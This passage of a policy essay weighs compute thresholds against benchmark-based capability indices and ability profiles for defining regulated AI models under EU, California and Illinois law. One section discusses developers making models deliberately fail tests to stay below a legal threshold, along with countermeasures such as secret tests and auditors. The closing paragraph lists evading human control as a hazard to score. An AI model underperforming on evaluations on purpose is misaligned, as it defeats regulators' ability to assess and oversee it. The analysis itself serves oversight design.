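Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. Using a capability index instead of compute removes one layer. The gain is clearest in the EU, where the law refers to capabilities. California's law is about catastrophic risk, so an index would still be a proxy there.

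A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a law aimed at a handful of models would cover many more. More efficient training will also keep some very capable models below the threshold. An index tied to a recent reference model could adjust for both changes.

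The difference is clearest in distilled models. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six outside studies, gives average ability scores for 15 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 3.68, just below the 3.73 of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 58 times as many parameters. The 14-billion-parameter version of the distilled model averaged 4.13.

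The distilled models probably got this result partly because they reason at length before they answer. Maldonado points out that training compute is a poor measure for such models, because they use much of their compute to answer questions. An index can reflect this extra computation only if the test allows enough of it. In the EU proposal's worked example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it ran out of tokens.

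Testing costs much less than training. Under the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested, running their six benchmarks would cost a developer at most about $6,000 and take one person at most 18 days. According to *Legal Considerations*, training a model with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million in 2024. The regulator would bear most of the remaining cost of testing, since it would have to keep some questions secret, repeat tests with suspicious results and revise the battery.

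The rankings are also fairly stable. In the EU example, dropping one of the four benchmarks reversed the order of only about 4% of model pairs.

Maldonado often agrees with these arguments but doesn't call for a general index. Maldonado asks Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that the law addresses, and to update it regularly. A model's ability to find flaws in software would qualify, but its average score across mathematics, general knowledge and office work might not. The case against using compute is therefore stronger than the case for replacing it with a general factor.

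### Objections, and whether compute avoids them

Whoever chooses the benchmarks influences which models the law covers. A regulator can limit this influence by publishing its selection rules in advance and reporting which models would gain or lose coverage under other reasonable sets of benchmarks. Compute thresholds involve choices too, and Maldonado argues that neither the EU's threshold nor the American one has a strong technical basis. SB 53 also doesn't make clear whether the compute used to generate training data counts.

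But choosing a compute threshold takes only a few decisions, which a legislature can make itself and ordinary readers can understand. An index requires many more, including which benchmarks, prompts and token limits to use, and experts would have to revisit them at every update. Few people would notice if one of those decisions moved a particular company's model across the threshold.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but they can't measure its capabilities until it exists. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions each year. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can check.

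How much the delay matters depends on the legal duty. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new model, when benchmark scores could easily be available. But it also requires large developers to assess risks from using their models internally, and a company might start using a model before anyone has run all the benchmarks. SB 1047's benchmark clause tried to solve this by using the performance one could reasonably expect from a model. Forecasts like Ruan and colleagues' would help estimate that performance, except for models near the threshold.

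Compute isn't completely predictable either. Cooley notes that later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold even if the original training run didn't.

An index may even be easier than compute for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat the public tests, but outsiders usually have to estimate compute from what the developer discloses about its hardware and data. *Legal Considerations* lists easy verification as a strength of compute, which is right for a regulator who can inspect the developer's records.

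A legal definition based on benchmarks can go out of date because benchmarks saturate, as several of the six in the EU proposal already have. Definitions based on compute have a similar problem. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American export controls defined supercomputers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations*, the government had to revise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

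An outdated compute threshold still clearly separates the models above it from those below it, even if that distinction is no longer useful. A capability index may stop separating the strongest models once they all score near the maximum on its tests. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, so the regulator needs new tests.

Adding new tests requires legal authority and takes time. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the tests updated every six months, but American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them. *Legal Considerations* estimates that this process takes from several months to several years, followed by a further delay of at least 30 to 60 days. A battery of tests could therefore be out of date before it took effect. Congress could shorten the process by statute, and agencies can sometimes skip parts of it for good cause.

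Courts might also overrule an agency's choice of benchmarks. Until the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about the term "small electric motors". The Department of Energy had included motors of up to three horsepower, but manufacturers argued that motors over one horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Now a court would decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

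A federal law that regulated "highly capable models" without specifying who defines that term would be open to the same dispute. Congress could avoid it by explicitly authorising an agency to choose the benchmarks and the threshold. If Congress authorised the agency only to update a compute figure, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure.

California has been reluctant to delegate the power to change legal definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General change them, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Unless that changed, every new set of benchmarks would need a new statute.

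**The incentive to score low.** A legal threshold on an index gives some developers a reason to score low, and a compute threshold likewise tempts them to stay just below it. The difference is that a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations really has used less compute, whereas a company whose model deliberately fails a test keeps all of the model's capability. (A company that stops early could make up some of the difference with distillation.)

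Burden and colleagues suggest restricting access to the tests and running them in controlled environments. Auditors could provide another check in Illinois. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to provide all reasonably necessary materials. The audits cover compliance with the act's existing duties, but if a future law added an index, auditors could compare the official scores with those the company recorded during development.

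Factor analysis produces a continuous scale with no natural cut-off for calling a model one of the "most advanced". Compute also lacks a natural cut-off, as do many quantities the law sets thresholds for, such as vehicle speed. An arbitrary threshold can still work if people can measure which side of it they are on.

*Legal Considerations* explains that the figure of 10^26 operations was chosen because the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would be outside existing experience. That reason no longer applied once companies had trained and released several such models. Compute still has the advantage of a stable unit, since an operation will be the same in 2030 as in 2023. The meaning of a point on an index may change over that time unless the regulator carefully links each battery of benchmarks to the last.

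**Specific hazards.** A general score can miss a model that is dangerous in one narrow field. A general compute threshold is worse, because a small model trained on specialised data may fall far below it. This is presumably why Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the general figure. Neither measure shows whether a model has effective safeguards. This objection is a reason not to rely on either measure alone, but it is not a reason to prefer compute.

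### Where an index could fit

The objections are strongest if an index is the only test. The law then couldn't apply until a model existed, developers would benefit directly from low scores, and small changes to the set of benchmarks could decide borderline cases. Most of these problems are less serious if a low score doesn't rule out further review and a high score leads only to more testing.

A law could screen models in three stages. It would use compute to identify models that need attention before they are trained, an index to identify others before release, and then specialised tests to check for hazards. The index threshold should be fairly low, because the later tests can clear harmless models.

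The law can miss far fewer models if it joins the first two tests, compute and the index, with "or" rather than "and". Suppose each test misses 20% of the models that need closer testing, and their misses are independent. The law then misses 4% of those models if exceeding either threshold is enough, and 36% if a model has to exceed both. If the two tests always missed the same models, the law would miss 20% either way. Their misses probably overlap only partly, since compute misses efficient and distilled models that an index would find.

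A more cautious option keeps compute as the default and lets developers use an index to argue for an exemption. Maldonado describes the EU's rules this way, although a low score alone probably wouldn't be enough under Article 52. This would exempt some ordinary models as more of them pass the compute threshold. It would not cover capable models below the threshold, and only developers who want a low score would ask for the test. The regulator should therefore run the test, or at least see the developer's internal results.

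An uncertainty band around the threshold would better reflect the uncertainty about borderline models. In the EU proposal's worked example, chance on GPQA alone would typically move a model's index by about 0.12, which is seven answers at 0.0165 each. A band twice that size on either side would extend 0.23 above and below the threshold. It would include Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, the three models whose status depended on which benchmarks were included. Such models could take a second battery or go straight to hazard tests.

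A small error can still put a model on the wrong side of a band's edge, but the consequence is an extra test rather than the full set of legal duties.

If missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one, the regulator could exempt only models that score clearly below the threshold. With a cutoff 1.64 standard errors below the threshold (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the score), a model whose true capability is exactly at the threshold would have a 95% chance of being covered, instead of 50%. The rule would also cover more models whose true capability is below the threshold. A model's true capability would have to be about 3.3 standard errors below the threshold for it to have a 95% chance of exemption.

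*Legal Considerations* also discusses a definition based on how well regulators understand a model. US chemicals law works somewhat like this, since the government keeps a list of existing substances and treats any other substance as new. Regulators could apply the idea to AI by using an index to flag models that score clearly above every model already assessed. The threshold would rise as regulators assessed higher-scoring models, and nobody would need to decide what score counts as dangerous. However, the index would miss a model with an ordinary overall score and an unusual new skill, so regulators would also need to look at separate abilities.

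### Profiles instead of one number

A profile reports several abilities separately. Burden and colleagues propose one for a different question under the AI Act, whether a model is general-purpose. They start from 14 abilities and choose four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of the domains have two parts each, so the profile has six scores. They acknowledge that other selections would be defensible.

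Their method comes from work by Zhou and colleagues. A language model rates more than 16,000 questions on how much of each ability they demand. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator uses questions that demand level 3 reasoning and no more than level 3 of any other ability. A model's score is the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. A threshold on such a scale would be easier to explain than 0.99 on a principal component, and a regulator could replace old questions without changing the meaning of the levels. But the highest levels would be hard to check, because testing a level 5 question directly would take around 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions instead.

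A profile still has to produce a yes or a no. Burden and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on their 15 models. Three kinds of average treat weaknesses differently. The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, the geometric mean does so less, and the harmonic mean penalises weak areas most. Their table of averages gives these results, which are the same for all three:

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Lowest-scoring model included (arithmetic mean) |
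|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 | Llama 3.2 90B (3.63) |
| 3.5 | 8 | Llama 3.2 90B (3.63) |
| 3.75 | 5 | GPT-4o (3.90) |
| 4.0 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (4.13) |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (4.40) |
| 4.5 | 1 | OpenAI o1 (5.33) |

The type of average made no difference because most of the models were about equally good in every domain, but the threshold mattered a lot. At 4.0, the threshold that Burden and colleagues think fits regulators' expectations, the small distilled model would pass but GPT-4o, with an average of 3.90 in their table, would narrowly fail. Yet they mention GPT-4o as a model that this threshold includes and that people intuitively consider general-purpose. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 2.30, would fail at every threshold in the table, although it is hard to think of it as anything but general-purpose.

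Burden and colleagues also tried counting the scores that reach the threshold instead of averaging them. For many models, changing the required number by one changed whether the model qualified. For example, a model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold in all four domains has a 50% chance of passing each one because of measurement error. If the errors are independent, the model qualifies 6% of the time when the law requires all four domains, 31% when it requires three, and 69% when it requires two. They suggest that three out of four might be reasonable, so that one weak domain doesn't exclude an otherwise general model.

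Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a much broader profile. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities, and each is worth 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
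| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are based on a judgement that breadth matters, not on a factor analysis of AI models. Psychologists built the underlying theory from more than a century of factor analyses of human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. Counting only the first four domains, for instance, would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 90% and GPT-4 from 27% to 45%.

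One clear advantage of weights from a theory over weights from PCA is that they can include abilities that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. If every model in a score matrix had a zero in that column, PCA couldn't even standardise it, because the standard deviation would be zero. PCA therefore can't weight an ability until some models acquire it, and a regulator might well want to know when that happens.

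The choice of average would matter a great deal here, unlike in Burden and colleagues' data. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each score zero in at least one of the ten domains, so a geometric mean would give both a total of zero. An arithmetic mean can hide a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and be much less useful than that total suggests. They recommend publishing the score for every domain alongside the total.

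Hendrycks and colleagues also address saturation by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. They accept that different people may arrive at different scores. This flexibility suits research better than law, because a company facing legal duties would have good reason to contest an unfavourable score.

Human abilities may also be the wrong ones to measure in a law about catastrophic risk. A model doesn't need musical judgement to help someone make a weapon, and better reaction times would raise its AGI score without making it noticeably more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that can create pandemic pathogens or wage cyberwarfare separately from AGI, and say such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

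A profile for this purpose would instead have separate scores for biology, hacking and the ability to evade human control. That is close to what Maldonado proposes, and to the thresholds that SB 53 already requires large developers to set. The main difference is that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds for the same hazard, whereas a federal definition would apply the same ones to all of them.
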